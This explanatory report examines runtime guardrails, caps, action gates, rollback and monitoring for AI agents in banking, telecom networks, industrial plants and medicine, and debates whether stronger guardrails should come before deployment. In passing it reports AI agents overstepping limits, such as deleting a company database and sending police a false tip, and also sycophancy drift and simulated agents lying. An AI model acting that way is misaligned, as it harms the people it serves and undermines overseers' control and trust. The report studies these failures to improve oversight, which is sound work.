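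Even a generous automatic limit on positions would have greatly reduced Knight's loss. Knight accumulated unwanted positions of $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold short. If these grew steadily, their total would have passed $100 million after about 40 seconds. If the loss grew in proportion, stopping there would have limited it to about $7 million. These figures are rough, but they show why time to harm matters regardless of the cause. Senior staff saw the positions building up when the market opened, but the software kept trading while engineers looked for the fault. An AI agent that drifted into the same behaviour would have been just as hard to stop by hand.

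### Pre-trade controls

The SEC had already adopted a rule against this kind of failure. Rule 15c3-5, from November 2010, requires brokers with direct access to a market to have controls reasonably designed to block:

- orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, added up for each customer and for the whole firm;
- orders whose price or size is clearly wrong, singly or over a short period;
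- orders that appear to be duplicates.

These pre-trade controls are action gates for trading, and they must work before an order reaches the market. The broker must also review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply.

Knight had reviewed its own controls and concluded that it complied with the rule, but it had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router failed. When leftover test data cost it nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, Knight fixed only the system involved. After the 2012 failure, it agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule, according to the SEC (2013).

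The rule does not cover a bank's payment or credit agent. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) and a group of financial companies have proposed similar controls for agents, called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). According to Fintech News Singapore, SAFR concerns agents that can, for example, start payments, submit trading orders or approve credit. The institution defines what the agent may do, checks each proposed action before it happens and keeps a record. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* explains that this is needed because agents act too fast for people to intervene. But SAFR is voluntary, and Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that it is not a supervisory expectation either.

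### What a cap can't stop in a credit agent

Suppose the bank uses another agent to decide on personal loans. The agent receives 2,000 applications a month, for an average of £10,000 each, and approves 60% of them. It therefore lends about £570,000 a day over 21 working days. Ordinary software blocks any loan above £25,000 and stops all lending for the day once the total reaches £800,000.

| What goes wrong | Attempted lending per day | Do the limits stop it? |
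|---|---|---|
| The agent approves a loan of £2 million | Over £2 million | Yes, before the money leaves |
| An update makes it approve every application | About £950,000 | Yes, once lending reaches £800,000 |
| It approves as many loans as before, but to people less likely to repay | About £570,000 | No, and the defaults appear months later |
| It refuses more of one group and approves more of another | About £570,000 | No |

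The last of these faults could continue for years. Suppose 500 of the monthly applicants are self-employed and 1,500 are employees, and in January the agent approves 60% of each group. Its approval rate for the self-employed then falls by two percentage points a month, while it approves enough extra employees to keep the total at 1,200 loans a month. By December, it approves 38% of self-employed applicants and 67% of employees. Over the year, it refuses 660 more self-employed applicants than it would have at January's rate, although the bank lends the same amount every month.

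A spending cap cannot detect a wrongly refused loan, because a refusal moves no money. The stability index that credit modellers use would not change either if the bank applied it to the applicants, because the same kinds of people are applying. The loan records will not reveal the mistake, because they cannot show whether someone who was refused a loan would have repaid it.

Counting approvals for each group would reveal the change if the bank compared the counts with a fixed baseline. With 500 self-employed applicants a month, the difference between two months has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a 2-point fall since last month is weak evidence of a change. But by May the rate is 8 points below January's, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time. A bank that compares each month only with the previous one may never notice the decline. An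 annual review would reveal it, but by then the bank would already have refused most of the 660 people.

The gap might also be justified, for example if self-employed people's incomes had become less stable. Staff could check by reassessing a random sample of the refused applications without seeing the agent's answer. If the affected group overlaps with one that discrimination law protects, the bank could be breaking the law even when all its lending limits are working.

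### How banks limit agents now

There is little public evidence on how banks limit the AI agents they have deployed. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, UK financial firms reported that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. The technology has changed a lot since then, and the figures do not measure how many firms use caps, action gates or tested fallbacks.

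In October 2026, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that US regulators were asking banks whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. The report relies on unnamed sources and does not give the banks' answers.

Customers' own agents are another problem. MAS chief Chia Der Jiun said in November that many financial institutions have not yet set terms or channels for these agents, according to *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds* (Tan, 2026). *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details, warns MAS chief* (Goh, 2026) reports that Chia also warned customers against sharing their login details with agents because safeguards are still too weak. An agent with a customer's password can generally do anything the customer can do online, much as the agent at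 PocketOS could use a token that gave access to the whole account. MAS plans a "know your agent" protocol that would let a bank check who an agent acts for and what it is allowed to do.

### Many banks, few models

A bank can control its own agent well and still be exposed to a failure that affects many banks at once. Suppose each of 40 banks has a 1% chance on any day of having to stop its payment agent because of a faulty model update. If the banks use 40 unrelated models, ten of them will practically never stop on the same day. If they all rent one model and every update affects them all, all 40 will stop together on three or four days a year. Each bank's own risk is the same in both cases, so a bank cannot detect the difference by testing only its own agent. The fallback may also fail if all 40 banks plan to switch to the same second vendor, which may not have the capacity to serve them.

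Shared models could also leave more applicants refused by every lender. If five lenders each refuse 62% of self-employed applicants and decide independently, all five will refuse about 9% of those applicants. If they use one model that always gives the same answer, all five will refuse 62%. Real lenders fall in between, because they already share credit data but set their own policies. Faults in a shared model can also affect some customers more than others, as Anthropic's routing bug did in 2025.

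Banks seem to concentrate on a few suppliers. In the 2024 UK survey, the top three model providers accounted for 44% of firms' mentions of model providers. This figure doesn't measure how much of the firms' work depends on those suppliers.

Current guidance deals with this mainly one bank at a time. SR 26-2 recommends considering whether several of a bank's models rely on the same data or assumptions. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that institutions remain accountable for AI that third parties supply. This gives each bank a reason to test its vendor's AI, but a bank usually can't find out how many of its rivals use the same model. The OCC's framework already suggests that banks keep a complete inventory of their AI systems, including where each came from. Supervisors could combine these inventories to see which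 models and fallbacks many banks share.

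## What telecom, energy and other infrastructure require

Banks and hospitals depend on telephone networks and electricity, so a fault in an AI system that helps run either one can harm people who don't know the system exists. Engineers in these industries have long kept the equipment that prevents disasters separate from the equipment that runs the plant. Much of the new AI guidance extends that practice, but little of it is binding yet.

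### What AI controls in a telephone network

Dialogic's *Managing AI use in telecom infrastructures* (2020) lists adjusting radio signals, managing power and routing traffic as the main early uses of AI in telecom. Operators now also use it to find and repair faults. According to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*, T-Mobile's network made around 30,000 antenna adjustments during a winter storm in January 2026. Reviewing them at one minute each would have taken staff about 500 hours.

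The industry association TM Forum grades this kind of automation from 0 to 5. The definitions below come from its *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024), and the examples apply them to switching off cells at night.

| Level | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Helps with monitoring only | An engineer reads a traffic chart and switches cells off |
| 1 | Carries out one repetitive subtask | A script switches off the cells an engineer lists |
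| 2 | Runs specific units under fixed rules | Software switches off any cell whose traffic stays below a set limit |
| 3 | Adjusts itself to changing conditions in some parts of the network | Software varies the limit within policies that staff write |
| 4 | Predicts and decides across several parts of the network | Software forecasts demand and chooses which cells to switch off |
| 5 | Runs every service throughout its life | Software also sets the goal |

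An operator can reach Level 4 for one task and remain at Level 2 elsewhere, because TM Forum awards the level for a single task in one part of a network. Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026) describes the validation that Australia's NBN Co received in June 2026. The validation covers how the company's fixed wireless network handles a weather condition that bends radio signals. An AI agent predicts the problem, finds the cause and carries out a fix, with automatic rollback.

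By June 2026, TM Forum had awarded 40 such validations to 17 operators. Estimates of overall progress vary widely. TM Forum's March report places most operators between Levels 2 and 3, while ovr.news' *TM Forum Tracks Telco Network Autonomy* (2026) reports the association's industry estimate as 1.5 to 2.1. Fierce Network also cites an Accenture study that puts 79% of operators at Level 0 or 1. In TM Forum's own survey, 21% of respondents put their company at Level 3 or above, up from 19% a year earlier, but with only 125 respondents, that rise could easily be chance. TM Forum found its assessment tool too subjective and is revising it.

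The levels measure how much the software does, not how safely it does it. In a survey of 130 operators reported in Newman's *Why trust and assurance are key to AI success*, 72% were confident that their AI was trustworthy, but only 14% could produce evidence that an outsider could review.

### A controller that switches off cells at night

Radio equipment uses electricity even when nobody is calling, so operators save energy by switching off some cells during quiet hours. TDC Net has a Level 4 validation for saving energy in its radio network, according to Fierce Network's *TM Forum launches first industry validation for autonomous network progress*.

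Suppose an AI controller manages a city's 2,000 mobile network cells and normally switches off 600 of them between 1 and 5 a.m. It learned from a year of data in which a business park was empty at night. Then a warehouse with 400 night workers opens there.

1. The controller predicts almost no demand and switches off the park's cell, leaving a more distant cell to cover the area.
2. The distant cell's signal reaches the streets but not 40% of the warehouse floor, because the walls are metal.
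3. A worker collapses there, and a colleague's phone has no signal for an emergency call. Phones can usually make such calls through a rival's network, but rivals may have switched off their cells too.
4. The call never reaches the network, so the operator has no record of a failure. The switched-off cell records no traffic either, so retraining teaches the controller that the park is still quiet.

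About ten emergency calls a year will fail if workers attempt two a month during those hours, from random places in the warehouse, and no other operator's signal reaches them. This is data shift. The controller's own decisions hide its mistakes, as with the fraud model that learned only from completed payments.

A minimum-coverage rule addresses this failure. Ordinary software blocks a cell from being switched off unless the remaining cells provide a usable signal everywhere people might be, including indoors. The rule doesn't use the traffic forecast, so forecast errors don't affect it. But it depends on a coverage map, which can also go out of date. If the map shows an open field where the warehouse now stands, the software will allow the switch-off.

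Limiting how fast the controller can switch cells off protects against larger failures. Suppose a broken data feed shows at 6 p.m. that the whole city has no traffic. Without a limit, the controller might switch off all 2,000 cells within minutes. A limit of 40 cells every ten minutes gives staff time to notice. Switching off the usual 600 cells would then take about two and a half hours, so the operator would lose some of the energy saving. The limit should not apply to switching cells on, because a disaster may require all of them at once.

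Automatic rollback reverses changes that cause detectable problems. After each batch, software compares dropped calls, failed connections and the load on neighbouring cells with their usual values. If any is far outside its normal range, the software turns the batch back on and blocks further changes. At 6 p.m. the neighbouring cells would quickly become overloaded, so the rollback would probably start after the first batch or two.

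Rollback would not help the warehouse workers, because phones without a signal cannot report the problem until they reconnect. The operator could find such gaps by leaving each cell on for one night in 20, chosen at random. It would see the warehouse's traffic after about three weeks on average and lose only 5% of the energy saving.

The fallback in this example is unusually good, because leaving every cell on wastes electricity but keeps everyone connected.

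### When controllers work against each other

A network may have several controllers with different goals. Suppose one saves energy by switching off any cell with a load below 20% if a neighbour can carry its traffic. Another prevents congestion by switching a cell back on when its neighbour's load exceeds 35%. Two neighbouring cells of equal capacity each have a load of 18%.

1. The energy controller switches off the first cell, and the second cell's load rises to 36%.
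2. The congestion controller wakes the first cell, and both loads return to 18%.
3. The energy controller switches off the first cell again.

If the controllers take turns every 15 minutes, the cell goes off and on eight times between 1 and 5 a.m., and each switch may drop calls. Both controllers are working as designed. Raising the waking limit to 45% would stop this loop, because two loads below 20% add up to less than 40%. A third controller that adjusts antennas could create a different loop, so a more general solution is to set a minimum time between changes to a cell and decide in advance which controller has priority.

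Testing each controller alone would not reveal the problem. *Hybrid AI for AI-Native RAN Control* (2026), a paper on AI in radio networks, finds that capability benchmarks evaluate functions in isolation and cannot by themselves assess a system's decisions from end to end.

### Which telecom rules are binding

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, approved a standard for monitoring AI in telecom networks, Recommendation Q.4081, on January 13, 2026, according to ITU's *Methods and metrics for monitoring Machine Learning/Artificial Intelligence in future networks* (2026). The standard covers input data, model performance, computing resources and drift. CADE's *ITU adopts standard for monitoring AI systems in telecom networks* describes it as guidance, not a mandatory rule. Such monitoring could still miss the warehouse, because a switched-off cell supplies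 no data to compare.

ETSI, a European standards body, publishes EN 304 223, a standard for securing AI systems. TelecomTV's *ETSI issues standard for AI model security* lists the threats it addresses, including corrupted training data and hidden instructions. An operator could defend against all of these and still have a controller whose forecasts are outdated. Such standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

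India already requires operators to use certified equipment. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) points out that this certification mainly covers electromagnetic interference, safety and conventional security, and recommends adding AI robustness. India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre proposed standards for rating robustness in 2024, but they were voluntary, according to Suraksha P (2024) in *MeitY, DoT at work on projects for fair AI development*. BharatNet's *DoT Says, India Leading the Way in Drafting Global Standards* reports that the centre has released a fairness standard and is still developing the one on robustness.

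The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) published draft guidelines on October 30, 2026. The draft would require approval before an AI system is used, and reports of critical and high-severity incidents, according to EconoTimes' *India’s TRAI Proposes AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities* (2026). Hindustan Times' *TRAI wants telcos to report serious AI failures to the regulator* (2026) reports that operators would also be accountable for AI they buy from vendors. Free Press Journal's *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory* notes that the draft did not set deadlines for incident reports. Comments were due by November 27.

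The Pioneer's *TRAI chief urges safeguards and oversight for telecom AI* (2026) reports two tests that TRAI's chairman, Anil Kumar Lahoti, suggested in September: whether an operator can quickly override a wrong decision, and whether services can continue when an AI function fails. The cell controller passes both if staff can turn on every cell without it.

Older laws may matter more than any of these documents. EU telecom law already requires providers of voice services to take all necessary measures to keep emergency services reachable, and that duty applies whether a person or an AI system switches off a network cell.

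### Why plants keep protection separate from control

Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment, such as boilers, pumps and power lines. In a boiler, a controller adjusts the burner to keep the pressure steady. A separate protection system has its own pressure sensor and cuts off the fuel if the pressure gets too high.

Suppose the controller lets the pressure rise dangerously once every ten years, and the protection fails on 1% of the occasions when it has to act. If the failures are independent, an accident happens about once in 1,000 years. Now suppose both systems use the same sensor, and 10% of the controller's dangerous errors occur because that sensor reads too low. The protection fails in all of those cases, so the accident rate is

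0.1 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.0109 a year

or about one accident every 92 years. Sharing one sensor has made accidents 11 times as frequent. Separate protection also needs its own software, so that an update to the controller can't change it. Like the simple controller in the Simplex design, it then works whatever the AI does.

Drift in the AI still affects safety. If the controller gets worse and the pressure reaches the limit once a year instead of once a decade, accidents become ten times as frequent, even though the protection is as reliable as before. Engineers can therefore detect drift simply by counting how often the protection acts, and they need that count to choose the right integrity level.

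Protective equipment on a power grid can also spread a failure. If two lines each carry 60% of their capacity and the equipment disconnects one, the other has to carry 120% and may disconnect too. Grid operators therefore try to leave enough spare capacity to survive the loss of any one line. An AI system that plans power flows should have to leave the same margin, and separate software should enforce it.

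### Joint guidance on AI in operational technology

Nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on December 3, 2025. The guidance lists model drift among the main risks and notes that a change to a production process can make a model less accurate.

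Its firmest advice is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. It finds that plants typically use smaller predictive models near the equipment, for example to detect early signs of a fault, and language models in business systems. It recommends sending data out of the plant's network for analysis, so that the AI system doesn't need a permanent connection to that network. An AI system that only recommends maintenance then has no direct way to open a valve.

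For AI that does control equipment, the agencies advise limiting its use without a person involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also recommend that operators:

- record a known good state and set safe limits for the equipment;
- decide in advance when poor AI performance should return control to conventional automation or to people;
- keep staff able to run the plant by hand and to check the AI against other sensors;
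- obtain the power to disable AI features that vendors build into equipment.

This advice is sound and treats the fallback as part of the design, but it gives no numerical limit for drift, and the right limit would differ between a water pump and a gas turbine. The agencies acknowledge that current AI standards mostly suit office computing, and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards of industrial plants. Following the guidance is voluntary.

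### Careful adoption of agents

On May 1, 2026, CISA and five partner agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US released guidance on agents, as CISA (2026) announced. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) mainly concerns agents built on large language models. It sorts their risks into five groups:

| Risk group | Example from the guidance |
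|---|---|
| Privilege | A purchasing agent has broad access, so an attacker who takes over one of its minor tools can approve payments |
| Design and configuration | A support agent relies on permissions it received at start-up, even for actions that need a fresh check |
| Behaviour | An agent told to maximise uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | Agents keep passing unclear tasks to one another until the system runs short of resources |
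| Accountability | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and scattered logs hide which one caused it |

The agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and widen the agents' access and independence in stages. If tests reveal failures, organisations should reduce both. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. To address drift, the agencies recommend monitoring for data drift, comparing an agent's current goals with an approved baseline before it acts, and keeping earlier versions for rollback.

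It concludes that until methods and standards mature, organisations should expect agents to behave unexpectedly and put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". For infrastructure, reversibility has to cover an action's consequences as well as the action itself, because an operator can switch a cell back on in minutes but cannot undo an emergency call that failed while it was off.

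This caution is hard to reconcile with the telecom industry's plans. Telecoms Tech News reports that 81% of operators aim for Level 4 or above by 2030, and NBN Co's validated system already uses an agent to carry out repairs. The two can be compatible if an agent has one narrow job and a tested rollback, but the guidance does not define "low-risk" precisely. It tells organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and lets them set the threshold.

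The agencies also suggest having redundant agents validate each other's outputs. This is a weak check if the agents run on similar models, so the agencies are right to recommend other controls too, including hard limits that agents cannot override.

### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU AI Act will impose binding duties on some of these systems. The 2024 Act classifies AI as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in managing or operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Its main duties would apply to a covered cell controller roughly as follows:

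| Duty | What the Act requires | What it could mean for the cell controller |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | The provider identifies, tests and reduces risks throughout the system's life | Test whether switching off a cell can leave a building without a signal |
| Human oversight | People can understand the system's limits, override it and stop it | Staff can turn on every cell without the controller |
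| Robustness | The system withstands errors and faults, and one that keeps learning limits harmful feedback loops | Leave random cells on so that retraining includes real demand |
| Monitoring after sale | The provider collects and analyses performance data throughout the system's life | The operator sends data on coverage gaps to the provider |

The provider is usually the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Organisations that use a high-risk system must also monitor it and tell the provider about risks they find. Providers must report serious incidents, and have at most two days to do so if an incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure.

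It's unclear whether the cell controller would count as a safety component. Its purpose is to save energy, and the Act's preamble describes infrastructure safety components as systems that directly protect equipment, people or property. But the 2024 definition also includes components whose failure endangers health and safety, and a controller failure could do that by causing an emergency call to fail. An AI system that monitors water pressure to prevent a burst main is a much clearer example of a safety component.

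The EU postponed these duties, which were due to start on August 2, 2026, through an amending regulation that took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* lists the new start dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those embedded in products. The December 2027 date applies to the infrastructure uses above because they are in the Act's Annex III.

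The Act doesn't specify how robust a system must be. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues for standards that depend on the context of use. The *Robustness guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, offers practical recommendations while a European standard on accuracy and robustness is being developed. Until that standard is ready, a provider has to choose its own tests and justify them.

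Another gap is that the 2024 text exempts most high-risk systems already in use when the duties start, until their design changes significantly. Drift caused by changing data involves no design change, so a high-risk system installed in November 2027 could become steadily less accurate for years without coming under these duties.

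## The argument for stronger guardrails before use, premise by premise

Much of the guidance on AI agents is voluntary, so banks, hospitals and network operators largely decide for themselves how strong an agent's guardrails must be before they use it. The case for strengthening them first goes as follows:

1. An AI system's behaviour can change after approval.
2. Nobody can foresee the change well enough to test for it in advance.
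3. In healthcare, banking, telecom and other infrastructure, harm can come before anyone detects the change.
4. Runtime guardrails reduce that harm at an acceptable cost.
5. Nobody has shown that present guardrails are sufficient.

Therefore, organisations should have stronger guardrails in place before use.

The conclusion doesn't follow from these five premises alone, because they leave out the harm that delay can cause. A hospital that postpones a useful system for a year may harm patients too. The argument needs a sixth premise, that waiting prevents more harm than it causes.

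### Premise 1: behaviour can change after approval

This premise has the best support. Anthropic traced Claude Code's decline to three edits with known dates, and an update made ChatGPT more flattering within days. Dhar and Sedoc (2026), in *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, add a case from DBOT, a group of agents they built to value companies the way the finance professor Aswath Damodaran does. They found that OpenAI's latest model, which was supposed to be less sycophantic, had also become gloomier about financial markets. They give no measurements, so this is only an impression.

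One objection is that staff and older software drift too. Employees get tired and learn shortcuts, and Knight Capital lost $460 million through a non-AI order router. But banks already limit what a clerk can pay out alone, and US brokers must have pre-trade controls regardless of what produced the order. Treating AI agents like staff would therefore mean limiting them too.

An agent's behaviour can also change across all its work at once. If 11 clerks share 500 invoices a day and one of them stops phoning suppliers to check them, about 45 invoices a day go unchecked, and a colleague may notice. If an update makes the payment agent stop phoning, all 500 go unchecked.

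Another objection is that some agents stay stable. GPT-5 mini kept to its goal almost perfectly in a simulated trading test. That supports lighter checks on the same version doing the same work, but the model drifted badly in a coding test. Stability on one measure can also hide problems on another. The Claude agents in the simulated town committed no crimes but told the most verified lies. And a perfectly stable agent will still make mistakes if the law changes and nobody updates it.

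### Premise 2: nobody can foresee the change well enough

This premise is too strong as worded. A bank can run an old and a new model on the same invoices before it switches, and it can test whether its rules survive compaction. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that tests will miss some harmful changes. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and nobody could have tested a sepsis alert on COVID-19 patients in 2018. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* reports that scholars consider harms from autonomous AI both more important and harder to anticipate.

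The weaker version is enough to justify a guardrail, because a daily cap on payments works even if nobody has predicted what will go wrong. The stronger version is a problem for anyone who wants proof before use. If nobody can foresee how an agent will change, nobody can test a learned monitor against those changes. Engineers can prove that a £300,000 cap will hold whatever the agent does, but not that a monitor will detect a new kind of fault.

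### Premise 3: harm can come before detection

The premise is true whenever a wrong action does harm before people can detect it and respond. An agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds, and Anthropic took 72 days to discover that its model had sent the police a false tip. Whether people can respond in time depends on the task, even within one hospital. Next-day review is usually soon enough to prevent harm from a mistake with acne cream, but not from a mistake with an infusion pump.

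The best reply to this premise is to change the conditions that make it true. Delays such as Railway's 48-hour undo period do this for some mistakes, and each such delay weakens the case for keeping the agent out of use.

But emergency calls can't be delayed at all, and delaying other decisions helps only if someone can recognise a mistake before the delay ends. The bank could hold every loan refusal for a week and still not know which of the refused applicants would have repaid.

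### Premise 4: guardrails reduce harm at an acceptable cost

Akkil and colleagues want software to enforce limits on agents, because a model may not follow limits set in a prompt. They rely partly on mathematical results about language models. One proof they cite shows that if a model has any chance of producing a behaviour, some prompt of limited length can bring it out. Another shows that filtering out harmful prompts is computationally intractable under standard cryptographic assumptions. They conclude that training and filtering can't guarantee safety, and that the software should check fixed conditions before it carries out any tool call.

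The conclusion is right about guarantees, but these proofs don't show how often a payment agent will fail on ordinary invoices. A small remaining failure rate may be acceptable when each failure does little harm. Gates also block only what their designers chose to block. For example, the simulated town's software blocked votes outside the town hall but not arson. Akkil and colleagues describe their own gates as a weak form of the idea.

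Guardrails also block useful actions, and this matters more as the model improves. The payment company in the earlier example handles a million actions a day, and its guardrail has a 5% miss rate and a 1% false alarm rate. On average, each missed fault costs £2,000 and each stopped action costs £10.

| Agent's fault rate | Daily harm without the guardrail | Daily harm with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | £2,000,000 | £209,400 |
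| 0.01% | £200,000 | £110,940 |
| 0.005% | £100,000 | £105,470 |

At a fault rate of 0.005%, the guardrail does slightly more harm than good. So people who say newer models may need fewer checks can be right, at least about checks that stop many harmless actions.

This assumes that the fault rate stays at 0.005%. If drift raises it back to 0.1%, the guardrail saves about £1.8 million a day. Otherwise it costs £5,470 a day, so it is worth keeping if the higher rate occurs on more than about one day in 330. The company might do better by reducing the false alarms, or by relying on a daily cap that almost never blocks a legitimate payment.

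The harm from false confidence is harder to estimate. Suppose staff used to catch 80% of bad payments, and they stop checking once the company installs a guardrail that catches 95%. The company is better off until drift raises the guardrail's miss rate above 20%. After that, more bad payments get through than before the guardrail was installed, and no staff are checking for them. The company could detect the decline by planting false invoices, but it would have to keep doing so for as long as it uses the guardrail.

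### Premise 5: nobody has shown that present guardrails are sufficient

A guardrail is sufficient if it keeps the remaining harm within a limit someone has set, so the premise can't be true or false of guardrails in general. But it is hard to dispute for learned guardrails in high-stakes work. Claude Code's checker missed 17% of a small set of real overreaching actions, and there is little public evidence on banks' guardrails.

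Medicine often lacks even the evidence needed to set a limit. Shroff (2026), in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*, reports that only 34 of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the FDA were linked to registered prospective trials. Researchers had evaluated three on outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital. These figures cover the devices, not their guardrails, but nobody can say how much harm a guardrail has to prevent until the harm done by the device has been measured.

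A serious objection is that some of the missing evidence can come only from use. Waymo could not have learned its crash rate over 271 million miles without driving them. This is a good reason to allow some use, but it doesn't justify starting at full scale.

Dhar and Sedoc think it is a mistake to demand hard guarantees from the technology, and they call such guarantees "practically impossible". They want laws and company monitoring to govern how people use AI and the consequences of that use. For each use, the operator would state how much the system's answers vary and whether that variation is acceptable. About two-thirds of DBOT's valuations fall within 7% of its average, while Damodaran gives the same answer each time if he has no new information. Dhar and Sedoc say they would trust DBOT much less if the 7% were 30%.

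Setting limits by use is sensible and fits the earlier definition of an adequate guardrail. But measuring variation is a poor substitute for measuring error. A system can give the same wrong valuation every time, and drift can move the average without changing the spread. Suppose DBOT values a share at $100 on average, and a new model lowers that to $85. If two-thirds of the valuations still fall within 7% of the average, the disclosed figure does not change, although a client who relies on DBOT might now sell. To detect this, the operator would also have to compare the average with a fixed baseline and, eventually, with how the share performed.

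### What waiting costs

Robert Wachter, head of the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, argues for adopting AI faster. In *Stop Worrying, and Let A.I. Help Save Your Life* (2026), he warns against setting an "impossibly high bar" for AI, far above the one doctors set for themselves. In the Tradeoffs interview *We Can't Afford All These Humans* (2026), he points out that many people without good insurance can't get a doctor's appointment and end up in the emergency room. For them, the alternative to an AI system may be no care until they are very ill.

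A study Microsoft published in October 2026 seems to show how much could be lost through delay. Its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and individual physicians worked through the same kinds of simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests. The scores below come from EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

| Cases | MAI-DxO correct | Physicians correct |
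|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from a medical journal | 83% | 36% with reference materials, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

Taken at face value, these results imply that the system would correctly diagnose 470 more of 1,000 very hard cases than a physician with reference materials would. A hospital network that sees 1,000 such patients a year would make 470 fewer correct diagnoses if it delayed using the system for a year to improve the guardrails.

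That is probably far too high as an estimate of what patients would lose, because simulated cases leave out a lot:

- **Real patients.** In the simulation, software answers questions from a case file. A frightened patient may forget a symptom or be too ill to speak.
- **Colleagues.** Microsoft compared its system with individual physicians. In a hospital, a generalist can send a puzzling case to a specialist.
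- **Healthy people.** The very hard cases include no healthy patients, so they can't show how often the system would find a disease that isn't there. If one patient in 1,000 has a rare disease and the system wrongly suspects it in 2% of the others, there will be about 20 false alarms for each real case.
- **Treatment.** A correct diagnosis helps only if it arrives in time and leads to better care. The study did not measure patients' outcomes.
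- **Time.** A score on a fixed set of cases doesn't show how the system will perform after a year of updates, new tests and new patients.

The 2026 supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* finds that most studies comparing AI with clinicians use simulated or structured cases, and that their results don't establish safety or effectiveness in real care.

The advantage also looks smaller on real cases. *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (Michigan Public, 2026) describes an April study that included patients already treated at a Boston emergency department. An OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* (allenlimd) reports that the model was right 67% of the time at triage, compared with 50% to 55% for two attending physicians. The gap was 12 to 17 percentage points,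 compared with 47 on Microsoft's hardest cases, though the comparison is rough because the systems and cases differ. The model's answers did not affect anyone's treatment.

Breast screening provides better evidence. *AI Reads First* (Blackstone, 2026) describes a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which AI read the mammograms first. Screening with AI found 29% more cancers without increasing false alarms. If ordinary screening finds five cancers per 1,000 women, about 145 cancers would go undetected for longer for every 100,000 women screened without AI. Some might never have caused harm, but a screening programme would need a strong reason to delay using AI.

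Whether to wait for stronger guardrails depends on the size of the system's benefit. Suppose a medical system saves ten lives a year in ordinary use but has a 5% chance each year of a failure that kills 40 people, an average of two deaths a year. Six months' work on its guardrails would lower that chance to 1%. Waiting for the work to finish loses the five lives the system would have saved and avoids one expected death, a net loss of four lives. The better guardrails then save 1.6 lives a year, which makes up for that loss after two and a half years. If the system saved only one life a year, using it with the present guardrails would do more harm than good, so the hospital should wait.

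Wachter is also less opposed to guardrails than his title suggests. At the end of his article, which the blog Up@dawn 2.0 reproduces, he calls for close vetting of AI that acts without a clinician's supervision and of AI in insulin pumps and surgical robots, where a mistake can be catastrophic and a physician has little chance to check the result. He argues mainly for tools that advise a doctor. Microsoft's results, too, better support letting doctors consult such a system than letting it treat patients by itself.

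### Keeping agents out of some work altogether

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that the more control users give an agent, the greater the risk to people. They are most concerned about risks to human life. Mitchell also says, in the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Coming Age of Agentic AI*, that guardrails are where the field most needs innovation, because security and privacy have not kept up with deployment.

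Risk plausibly rises with autonomy, but that alone doesn't show how much autonomy to allow. An agent with full control over night-time antenna settings may be less dangerous than a supervised one that prescribes insulin, if the supervisor approves everything. The joint guidance on operational technology bases its limit on function instead, advising that large language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions.

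Anyone who wants to exclude agents from a function permanently has to reject premise 4 for that function, because if a guardrail could reduce the harm enough at an acceptable cost, the right policy would be to install it. The case for exclusion is therefore strongest where a mistake is immediately irreversible, nobody can specify the conditions for a safe action, and no working fallback exists. It is weaker where engineers can put a simple, verified protection system between the agent and the equipment.

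### Three different conclusions

People can accept much of the argument and still disagree about what to do. Some would allow no use until someone has proved that the guardrails work. Others favour staged deployment under guardrails. A third policy allows ordinary use and makes whoever is responsible pay for any harm afterwards. These policies need different premises:

| Premise | No use until proof | Staged deployment | Ordinary use with liability |
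|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Behaviour can change | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
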